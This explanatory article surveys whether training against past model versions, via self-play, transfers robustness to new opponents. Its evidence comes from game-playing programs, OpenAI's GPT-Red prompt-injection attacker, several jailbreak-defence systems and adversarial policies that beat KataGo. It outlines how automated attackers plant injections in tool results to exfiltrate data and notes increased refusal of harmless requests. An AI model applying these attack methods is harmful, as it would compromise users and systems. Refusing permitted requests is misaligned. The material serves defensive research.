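# Whether training against past versions of a model protects it against new kinds of opponent

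## What training against past versions is, and what would count as transfer

Self-play trains a computer program for a contest by having it compete against copies of itself instead of people or ready-made opponents. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Arthur Samuel, who experimented with it on checkers in the 1950s. The backgammon program TD-Gammon reached expert level through self-play, and AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, combined self-play with learning from human experts' moves.

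Many programs of this kind train against past versions of themselves as well as the current one. Developers save copies at intervals, and the program has to keep beating them as it learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to protecting language models. It describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack other language models, trained defending models against it, and used its attacks to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a model mistakes text planted in, say, a web page or an email for instructions.

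A program that beats all its past versions has learned something, but it may or may not have become harder to beat for an opponent it hasn't trained against, such as another developer's program or a person who has studied its weaknesses. Researchers disagree about how often it does.

### Checkpoints and opponent pools

These programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program acts and receives a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in its neural network (its weights) so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A checkpoint, or past version, is a copy of those weights from one moment in training. It can still play but no longer learns. All versions from one training run form a lineage, and so do attackers and defenders that have adapted to each other over a series of rounds.

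Freezing the opponent makes the learning problem easier, for a reason that Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, set out for simulated robots that wrestle, fence and box. Suppose the learner takes action a in situation s, and a frozen opponent takes action b with a fixed probability π(b | s). The chance that situation s′ comes next is then

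P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

When the opponent's policy π is fixed, the opponent is effectively part of the learner's environment, and the learner faces an ordinary single-player learning task. If the opponent is a copy of the learner's current self, π changes with every update, so the task changes too.

Each training game draws an opponent from a set called the opponent pool. Developers decide which versions enter the pool and how often each is drawn. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) found that when two simulated athletes each trained only against the other's most recent version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing random old versions of the opponent gave steadier training and more robust play. Other developers mix old and new versions. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played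 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions, while Rho and colleagues draw the newest checkpoint 60 to 80% of the time.

Drawing opponents uniformly from the saved versions still favours early ones over a whole run, because they have been available for more draws. The learner therefore spends much of its time against early opponents, which often play almost at random. Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct this by favouring later versions, but by their own account they overcorrected, and the results came to resemble plain self-play against the current copy.

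### Four ways of training

"Training against past versions" can mean any of four arrangements, and they expose the learner to quite different opposition.

The narrowest pits the learner against one frozen version. Training then pushes it towards a best response, which is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Nothing in the reward discourages a trick that works on that opponent alone. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, the attackers improved mainly against the defender they had trained on, did worse against defenders held out of training, and were more likely to settle on a few tactics. (They give no figures for this comparison.)

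A learner that trains against an archive of its past versions must do well against a mixture of opponents, not just the latest one. The classical model is fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player repeatedly plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a single setting, δ, that controls how much of its history the learner trains against. At δ = 0 the learner draws opponents from its whole history, at δ = 0.5 from the more recent half, and at δ = 1 it meets only its latest version.

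An opponent can also learn alongside the model. In the GPT-Red experiments, the attacker earns reward for a valid attack that works, the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing its original task, and both update during training. In the limiting case, a model plays against its current copy. Unlike a frozen opponent, a learning one can look for new weaknesses. In a controlled comparison by Wallace and colleagues, defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than those trained against frozen attackers. The distinction is less clear in real systems. In its full-scale run, GPT-Red faced a suite of OpenAI's past models, including GPT-5.5.

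Finally, a frozen pool may include outsiders, such as hand-written programs, players trained by other algorithms, or even players that move at random. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens this way. A new snapshot of the learner joined the pool every 10,000 games and none left, so the fixed opponents became a smaller and smaller share of the pool. To offset this, one training recipe kept the chance of drawing a fixed opponent at 40% or higher. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained against a league of strong opponents, a buffer of its own frozen past versions, and a set of deliberately flawed hand-made players. Once an outsider has joined the training pool, it no longer counts as a new kind of opponent in testing.

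### Three grades of transfer

Transfer means that a program's gains against its training opponents also appear against opponents it did not train against. How impressive the transfer is depends on the new opponents.

The weakest grade of transfer is to older versions, meaning the program beats the versions that came before it. If those versions were in the training pool, beating them only shows that the program has retained what it learned, and a program can fail to do even that. Hernandez and colleagues trained one program against only the more recent half of its past versions, in Connect Four and in a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors. Each version tended to beat the versions in that half and lose to those that had just dropped out of it. When the pool included all past versions, each version beat most of its predecessors.

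Transfer to the next opponent of the same lineage is a harder test than beating past versions. Old versions pose problems the learner has already met, whereas the next opponent will have trained against what the learner does now. In a self-play run that keeps improving, every version beats its predecessors and loses to its successor, so a learner can beat every past version and still lose to the next opponent every time.

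Once a system is deployed, the transfer that matters is to outside opponents. These may be separately trained programs, people, or adaptive attackers, which are built or adjusted to target the finished system. The next opponent in a lineage will share much of the learner's style of play because the two have the same training history, but an outsider may not.

Players can do much worse with a partner from a separate training run, even when the runs differ only in their random seed. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by repeating the same training with different seeds and then pairing players from different runs. In a game of laser tag on a small map, players that had trained together earned a combined 30.44 points per episode, while players from separate runs earned 20.03, a drop of 34%. On the largest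 of three maps, the drop was 72%. In two other games, one about gathering apples and one about finding a path, it was 0.3% and 2.2%, which the team suggests is because those games did not require coordination. The score adds up both players' points, so it measures how far the two had adjusted to each other, not which of them would win.

An agent can also do well against some outside opponents and badly against others. Agents trained with Ananda Kumar's 40% floor recipe were the hardest to beat for a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, but they finished 17.7th of 20 on average in a playoff among trained agents, most of them from other recipes. Only the language models were new to them, because the random player and the bot had been in their training pool. Tests against people tend to be small. Rho and colleagues had four people play five games each against their sumo-wrestling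 agent, and the people won two of the twenty games.

### How to read a table of win rates

Researchers often report such results as a grid that pairs every version with every other. In the invented example below, V1 to V4 are successive checkpoints of one program, and X is a program someone else trained. Each number is the percentage of games the row's program wins against the column's program.

| | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | X |
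|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| V2 | 70 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 55 |
| V3 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| V4 | 90 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| X | 40 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 50 |

Each row is one program's record. The diagonal entry, where the program plays itself, is 50 by convention. Entries to the left of the diagonal are its results against older versions, and entries to the right, among the V columns, are its results against newer ones. V4 wins 90, 75 and 60% against its predecessors, so it passes the test of transfer to older versions. The entry just right of the diagonal shows transfer to the next opponent. For V3, this is its score of 40 against V4. V4 has no such entry because nobody has trained V5 yet.

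Each column shows how the learner's scores against one opponent change over training. In the V1 column, scores rise from 50 to 90, which looks like steady progress, but in the X column they fall from 60 to 20. The program became better at beating its own past versions and worse at beating the outsider. Someone who saw only the sixteen entries for V1 to V4 would have seen no sign of that decline.

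The table also contains a circle, in which V4 beats V1, V1 beats X, and X beats V4. This pattern, also found in rock-paper-scissors, is called intransitivity, and a separate body of theory deals with when it arises. Among the 20 best Exploding Kittens agents, Ananda Kumar found that 15% of all possible trios formed such a circle.

Hernandez and colleagues describe the ideal table for a lineage as having every entry above 50 to the left of the diagonal and below 50 to the right. They also warn against reading too much into such a table. In Connect Four, the program that trained on its whole archive beat its past versions by wider margins than a program trained by a rival method beat its own, but the rival's versions did better when the two lineages played each other.

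Some published grids instead put attackers in the rows and defenders in the columns, so the diagonal pairs opponents from the same stage of training and its values need not be 50. Biologists compare hosts and parasites from different generations in the same way and call it a time-shift test. In the grids of Lanctot and colleagues, the diagonal pairs players that trained together, and the other cells pair players from separate runs.

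### Averages, worst cases and the attacker's cost

A row of win rates can be summarized by its average or by its lowest entry, which is the worst case. Against the other four programs, V4 averages 61% and V3 about 58%, but V3's worst case is 40% and V4's is 20%. Which program is stronger depends on whether it will face a mix of opponents or an opponent who can choose the line of attack.

Ranking agents by the number of opponents they beat gives yet another order. In an example from Ananda Kumar, one agent wins 70% of its games against each of two opponents and 45% against each of two others. It wins 57.5% of its games overall but beats only two of the four opponents. Another agent wins 52% of its games against each of three opponents and 48% against the fourth. It wins only 51% overall but beats three of the four.

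A worst case taken from a table covers only the opponents in the table. Exploitability extends it to every possible opponent. It is the amount a strategy loses to its best response, compared with optimal play:

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the score that optimal play guarantees, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against it. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, optimal play guarantees an average of 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper and has an exploitability of 1, while a player who chooses at random with equal odds has an exploitability of 0. For a game as a whole, researchers usually average the figure over the players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it because tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that profit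 from those opponents' particular flaws.

*DeepStack* (2017) reports that the poker programs Act1 and Slumbot were statistically tied head to head, within 0.02 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per game. Act1 was better by 1.3 big blinds per game on an estimate of exploitability.

In large games nobody can compute a best response exactly, so researchers train an attacker and measure how well it does. Its success gives a minimum for how exploitable the model is. X holds V4 to 20% where optimal play would guarantee 50%, so V4 is exploitable by at least 30 points. An attacker's failure proves much less, since a better attacker may exist.

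Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a strategy that beats a player. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with chess in *Approximate Exploitability*. A strong player who loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because each has an opponent that always wins. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also looking at how hard the winning strategy is to learn, for instance how much training it takes. A defence can make that strategy much harder to learn without reducing exploitability.

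For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of either attempts or test cases in which an attack reaches its goal. The per-attempt and per-case rates can differ greatly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts per test case will succeed at least once in about 63% of cases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike quantities. A fall in the rate from one model version to the next is most informative when the attackers, the number of attempts and the criterion of success stay the same.

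### The three views

Some researchers hold that training against a long series of improving opponents gives a program general skill that also makes it harder for new attackers to beat. Others hold that the program masters only the kind of play its own lineage produces, so an opponent that plays differently can beat it even if the program looks strong. A third view is that the outcome depends on the structure of the contest. On this view, gains build up when strategies can be ranked on a single scale of strength, but training keeps returning to the same strategies when those strategies beat one another in a cycle.

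Researchers disagree about whether long mutual adaptation makes each side able to beat a wider range of opponents or merely returns it to old strategies. They also disagree about how much a better mix of opponents in the training pool can help, and whether any gain survives an attacker who is free to study the finished system. Human opponents pose a separate difficulty, because a person may be just another outside opponent or may play in ways that no past version did.

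## The view that the gains carry over to new attackers

Language models learn to resist attacks by training on a limited supply of examples. Developers usually get these from people hired to attack the model (red-teamers), other language models told to attack it, and real use. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model soon overfits to collections of this size, learning to resist the attacks in them but staying vulnerable to different ones.

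An attacker that learns can keep supplying new examples throughout training. Once the defender resists an attack, the attacker gets no reward for repeating it and has to find another, which the defender then trains on. The defender is supposed to learn a general rule, that instructions from the developer and the user outrank anything it reads in a web page or an email. Wallace and colleagues call this process a flywheel. A strong model is the starting point for a strong attacker, the attacker makes the next model more robust, and that model forces the next attacker to improve.

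### How GPT-Red learned to attack

Each round of the self-play loop behind GPT-Red runs as follows:

1. The system draws a task for the defender, such as researching a question on the web, and chooses which defending model will attempt it.
2. It picks a point where an outsider could plant text, usually the output of a tool such as a search engine or an email program. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting private data sent out.
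3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees the result and revises. Only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. Each side earns its reward, which for the defender depends on finishing the task as well as on resisting the attack, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

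The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real outsider could do. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not the way a tool works. Without the checks, it could earn reward by altering parts of the task that no outsider can reach, and the defender would train on impossible attacks. The defender also needs a reward for finishing the task, because otherwise it could win by refusing to do anything.

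Attackers are much more effective when they can revise their attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested this with a frozen model as the attacker, comparing repeated revision of one attack with the same number of independent attempts. Revision succeeded more often, especially when the attacker had many tries.

For the full-scale run against past defenders, OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, the newest of those defenders. The run took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of its recent production models. OpenAI used many defenders because, in early trials with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

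### How GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write injections for GPT-5.6, and mixed these injections with ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Because GPT-Red was no longer learning, attackers and defenders adapted to each other mainly from one generation of models to the next. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for training earlier production models, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (the paper and OpenAI's announcement differ on which).

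Wallace and colleagues also measured how often each attack in a set worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held back the stronger half for testing.

### Learning attackers compared with frozen ones

The evidence that an attacker should keep learning comes from smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues with direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message is meant to override higher-ranked instructions. In the comparison described in the first section, a learning attacker produced more robust defenders than frozen attackers did. The attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained only to be helpful, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. Some of the frozen attackers could rehearse, but even defenders trained against those improved more slowly and ended up less robust.

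But the test may have favoured defenders that had trained against the learning attacker. It averaged results over direct-injection benchmarks, and five of the six that Wallace and colleagues describe consist of attacks generated by their own attacker models, most of which were trained. A defender that had trained against such an attacker had probably seen similar attacks. The sixth benchmark comes from an online game in which people write the attacks.

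Wallace and colleagues also ran a time-shift test, pairing attackers and defenders from different points in the same run. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. If the two sides had only been cycling, later attackers would have lost the ability to beat early defenders. The attacker's skill evidently accumulated, at least on the one kind of task tested. The result is weaker evidence about the defender, because measuring its robustness to new attackers requires testing it against attackers from outside the run.

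Attackers that train against a frozen defender come to use a narrower range of tactics (see the first section). In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker trained against a fixed model used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender learned as well, no tactic made up more than 30%.

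In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not carry over. The team takes this as a sign that the attacker had learned to probe each model for its own weaknesses, as a general-purpose attacker should. But it also means that models have weaknesses that related models don't share, so a new model that resists every attack that worked on its predecessors may still have some of its own. Someone has to attack the new model directly to find them.

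### GPT-5.6 against attacks it had not seen

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, on datasets left out of its training, and on a whole domain left out of its training, in which the model works as a programmer with access to files and other tools. The share of attacks it resisted rose above 50% on every set and reached 89% on the best. The gains carried over to new material, although almost half of the attacks on the hardest set may still have worked. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases.

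GPT-Red then attacked each OpenAI model since GPT-5.3 in new scenarios taken from a public competition on indirect prompt injection. Its success rate fell with each generation and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of 3.77, 3.32 and 2.94% on OpenAI's indirect tests for the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

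These are rates per attempt, so a persistent attacker would do better. Ten independent attempts at 3.77% would succeed at least once about 32% of the time, though persistence would help less if the successes are concentrated in a few weak scenarios. OpenAI also ran the competition scenarios without the additional safeguards that surround the model in its products, so attacks were easier than they would be in practice.

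The largest improvement was on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning notes. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But an early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack, so the result mainly shows that OpenAI could fix a weakness that its own attacker had found. The two models also differ in many ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that exposure. Another research group independently found the same kind of attack at about the same time, which is better evidence that the gains carry over. If self-play attackers tend to discover what outsiders would have discovered anyway, training against them prepares a model for outsiders too.

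GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that human red-teamers wrote for the 2025 competition. (The automatic grader mistakenly recorded one success.) The red-teamers wrote these attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to it. The set may not have been very demanding either, since people succeeded in only 13% of the competition's scenarios even against the older GPT-5.1.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the same scenarios against GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). That figure is central to the case for transfer. GPT-Red wrote the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and was also the attacker in the test on competition scenarios, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist only GPT-Red's style of attack. Supporters of the transfer view can reply that GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than people are, so a model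 that resists it should also resist them.

The reply works if attackers differ only in strength. If they also differ in kind, a weaker attacker may succeed where a stronger one fails, just as paper beats rock but scissors do not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

GPT-Red has had less practice with some kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, which try to get a model to give help it should refuse, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The gains appear smaller against these attacks. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the versions released in ChatGPT that August, describes them as only comparable to their recent predecessors on multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI tested these versions at their lowest reasoning setting, whereas Wallace and colleagues used a high one, so the results can't be compared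 directly. The report also includes a test with known prompt injections, but earlier models had already resisted at least 99.8% of them, leaving almost no room for improvement.

OpenAI has so far shown that a stronger attacker produces a more robust model, but has not yet shown that the more robust model then leads to a still stronger attacker. Wallace and colleagues expect this second step, which would complete the flywheel. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI announced in September that GPT-Red had found injections that copy themselves between simulated agents, and said it would train future models against them.

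### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for transfer that covers every possible attacker. They treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The attacker writes a prompt y_A, the defender answers with y_D, and a scoring model assigns the exchange a value r between −1 and 1, with harmful answers below zero. The attacker chooses its strategy π_A to lower the expected score, and the defender chooses π_D to raise it:

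min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)].

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. If training reaches one, with the defender playing π_D*, then for every prompt y_A

r(y_A, π_D*(y_A)) ≥ 0.

The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender could refuse everything, so at equilibrium it must score at least zero. If some prompt drew an answer that scored below zero, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, which contradicts the assumption that neither side can gain by changing. So no such prompt exists, and the defender is safe against any attacker, whether or not it belongs to the lineage.

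Real training falls short of these conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach, and their experiments add reward terms that are not part of the basic game. The proof also assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt, but a trained attacker can only switch to prompts it finds. Training may therefore leave a weakness unrepaired if neither side comes across it. "Safe" here means judged safe by the scoring model, which can be wrong.

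The Self-RedTeam system uses one language model as both attacker and defender. The model trains against its current self, with no archive of past versions. The attacker disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious. The defender loses reward for refusing a harmless request, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model (Qwen2.5-14B) on a fixed collection of attacks. On disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark, the original model complied 74.2% of the time, the model trained on the fixed collection 50.5%, and the self-play model 37.2%. On another set of jailbreaks, the two trained models had nearly equal rates, at 10.4% and 10.6%. The model trained on the fixed collection quickly became almost perfect against those attacks during training, so its training score was a poor guide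 to its performance on other attacks.

Liu and colleagues also tested three automated attack methods that were not used in training. In one, PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers. Self-play cut PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell less, from 76% to 66%. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen model and all three methods, success rates fell by 31%. The gains therefore carried over to a limited extent.

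### Attack methods that played no part in training

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) think that part of the problem is how Self-RedTeam sets up the game. A single model trained both to attack and to defend receives conflicting training signals, and a strictly zero-sum reward lets the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their system, AdvGame, uses two separate models and rewards the attacker for getting the defender to mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. A judging model compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one.

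They then ran three established attack methods, PAIR, TAP and GCG, directly against the finished models. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once. GCG uses the target's internal workings to search for effective strings of text, which need not be readable. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each method succeeded. The last column shows AdvGame's own attacker, with ten tries per request.

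| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

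This is better evidence of transfer than GPT-Red's results on GPT-5.6, because AdvGame training used none of these three methods and each one adapts to the model it attacks. PAIR and TAP succeeded 74 to 84% less often against the AdvGame-trained models than against the originals. They did about as well as the attacker from AdvGame's own training run, so they gained little from being outside the lineage.

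The gains were smaller against GCG. Its success rate fell by 59% on the Qwen model and 43% on the Llama model, but remained around 25% on both, more than twice the rate of AdvGame's attacker. Self-RedTeam did about as well against GCG. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited their defence to readable attacks, reasoning that a separate filter can catch text that doesn't look like ordinary language. The gains were largest against attacks that were readable, like those used in training, even though different algorithms produced them.

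Part of the Llama model's robustness may also come from greater caution. It complied with 98.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before AdvGame training and 69.9% afterwards. The Qwen model's compliance fell much less, from 100% to 94.4%. OpenAI reports no loss of general capability in GPT-5.6 and attributes its gains to better resistance rather than a general tendency to refuse.

To test how much the learning attacker contributed, Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen training with an attacker that learned to format its output but not to attack better. On fixed sets of test prompts, the attack success rate rose from 8.5 to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3 to 15% on another benchmark, but only from 4.7 to 5.1% on a third, HarmBench. Other design choices mattered more. The WildJailbreak rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of in pairs, and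 to 49.5% when training stopped using a running average of the models' weights to generate its examples. Much of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam could therefore come from these choices rather than from the learning attacker.

### Training against an archive of attackers

Unlike Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of past versions of both the attacker and the defender. The defender is a tool-using model with 9 billion parameters. The attacker plants indirect injections, observes how the defender reacts and adjusts the next injection within the same task. Each side trains against the current version and a selection of earlier versions of the other.

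The main test uses the same attacker, with fixed weights, against every defender. The attacker succeeded in 41.3% of cases against the untrained model and 31% against one trained on fixed attack templates. Training attacker and defender together lowered the rate slightly, to 28.1%, and adding past opponents lowered it slightly again, to 25.8%.

The rate then dropped to 0.2% after the model trained further on worked examples. To make these, the team ran its saved attackers against two stronger language models and kept the runs in which those models resisted the attack and finished the task. Adaptation between the two sides mattered in this stage too. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 9% of the time after training on examples made with fixed attacks, but 0.25% of the time after training on the same number of examples made with the saved attackers. When a model that had not trained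 against a learning attacker was trained on the saved-attacker examples, attacks succeeded 6% of the time.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues then froze the finished defender and let an attacker continue learning against it. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.59% of cases. The team also gave four saved attackers two attempts each per case, and at least one of the eight attempts worked in 4.97% of cases. All of these attackers had the same base model as the defender, and the team notes that attackers built from other models could expose weaknesses that theirs miss.

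One of their outside tests, a benchmark called AgentLAB, had such an attacker: GPT-5.4 wrote and adapted the injections. It succeeded 37.4% of the time against the untrained defender, 15.8% after the two sides had trained together, and 14.1% after the worked examples. Training together accounted for most of the gain, and it reduced GPT-5.4's success proportionally more than that of the attacker in the team's own test. The worked examples had almost eliminated successful attacks in that test, but they made little difference against GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ as well as the attackers, but a success rate of 0.2% for a related attacker clearly did not imply a similar rate for an unrelated one.

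## The view that the gains stay local: superhuman Go programs beaten by new opponents

Some researchers think training within one lineage normally produces such a gap between related and unrelated attackers. Their best evidence comes from Go, where programs play far better than any person, so a general lack of skill can't explain their defeats.

Experiments of this kind began with weaker programs. Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained new opponents specifically to beat simulated humanoid athletes that Bansal and colleagues had trained through self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) recount in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that such an opponent can often win just by causing small changes in its victim's behaviour. But the athletes performed below human level, and more skilful ones might not have had this weakness, so the later team turned to Go to test this.

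### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. It learns by playing against itself and training on its most recent games. Before each move, it explores possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Researchers measure this search in visits, and more visits generally mean stronger play. KataGo's network from December 2023 needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

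Wang and colleagues trained a new program, the attacker, from random weights against a frozen KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network, which it could run on any position without seeing the weights. As a beginner, it would have lost every game to a superhuman opponent, so it first played early checkpoints of KataGo that didn't search at all. Whenever its win rate was high enough, it moved on to a later checkpoint or one with more search.

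The first attacker this process produced exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the team barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

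The team trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo, and this one did not rely on a trick with passing. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker used 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, though a later estimate was 10%.

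KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs can beat this attacker, yet the attacker beats KataGo. This is a real example of the circle in the first section's invented table. KataGo at 4,096 visits scored under 3% against the attacker. Optimal play guarantees at least 50% if players take each colour equally often, so KataGo was exploitable by at least 47 percentage points.

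Some of KataGo's weaknesses were specific to particular versions. An attack that worked on the latest version also worked on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack on that early checkpoint did poorly against both later versions.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures all of its stones. A cyclic group is one that closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. (The name refers to this shape and has nothing to do with cycling between strategies.)

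*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explanation for general readers, sets out the attack roughly as follows:

1. The attacker makes a small group inside territory that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside and begins to fill its liberties.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere on the board until it is too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures it.

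For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human amateur in KataGo's position would end the danger by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues played the same attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, and it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and since it loses to amateurs, it should hardly ever beat a superhuman program. People have also learned the attack and used it by hand against several programs. The programs were trained separately, so the likely cause is something shared in how developers build or train them.

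### Training on hand-made positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He added more examples as players found them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 KataGo, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original attacker.

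*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo had learned about rings in general or only about this attacker's rings. The original attacker was trained further against a defended KataGo, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, though its play had changed only slightly. This retraining took 8% of the computation used for the defence.

The table gives the main results for KataGo's official networks. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the network it attacked. Wang and colleagues tested the first two networks.

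| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate (%) | Attacker's cost (% of KataGo's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91 | 6 |
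| May 2024 | Third retraining | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| May 2024 | Third retraining | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |

Tseng and colleagues trained a "gift" attacker that doesn't use rings. To get a different kind of attack, they started from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered the ring. The new attacker steers KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason, in a shape where KataGo would normally capture one stone back. Most versions of the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position, and here that rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the forbidden moves.

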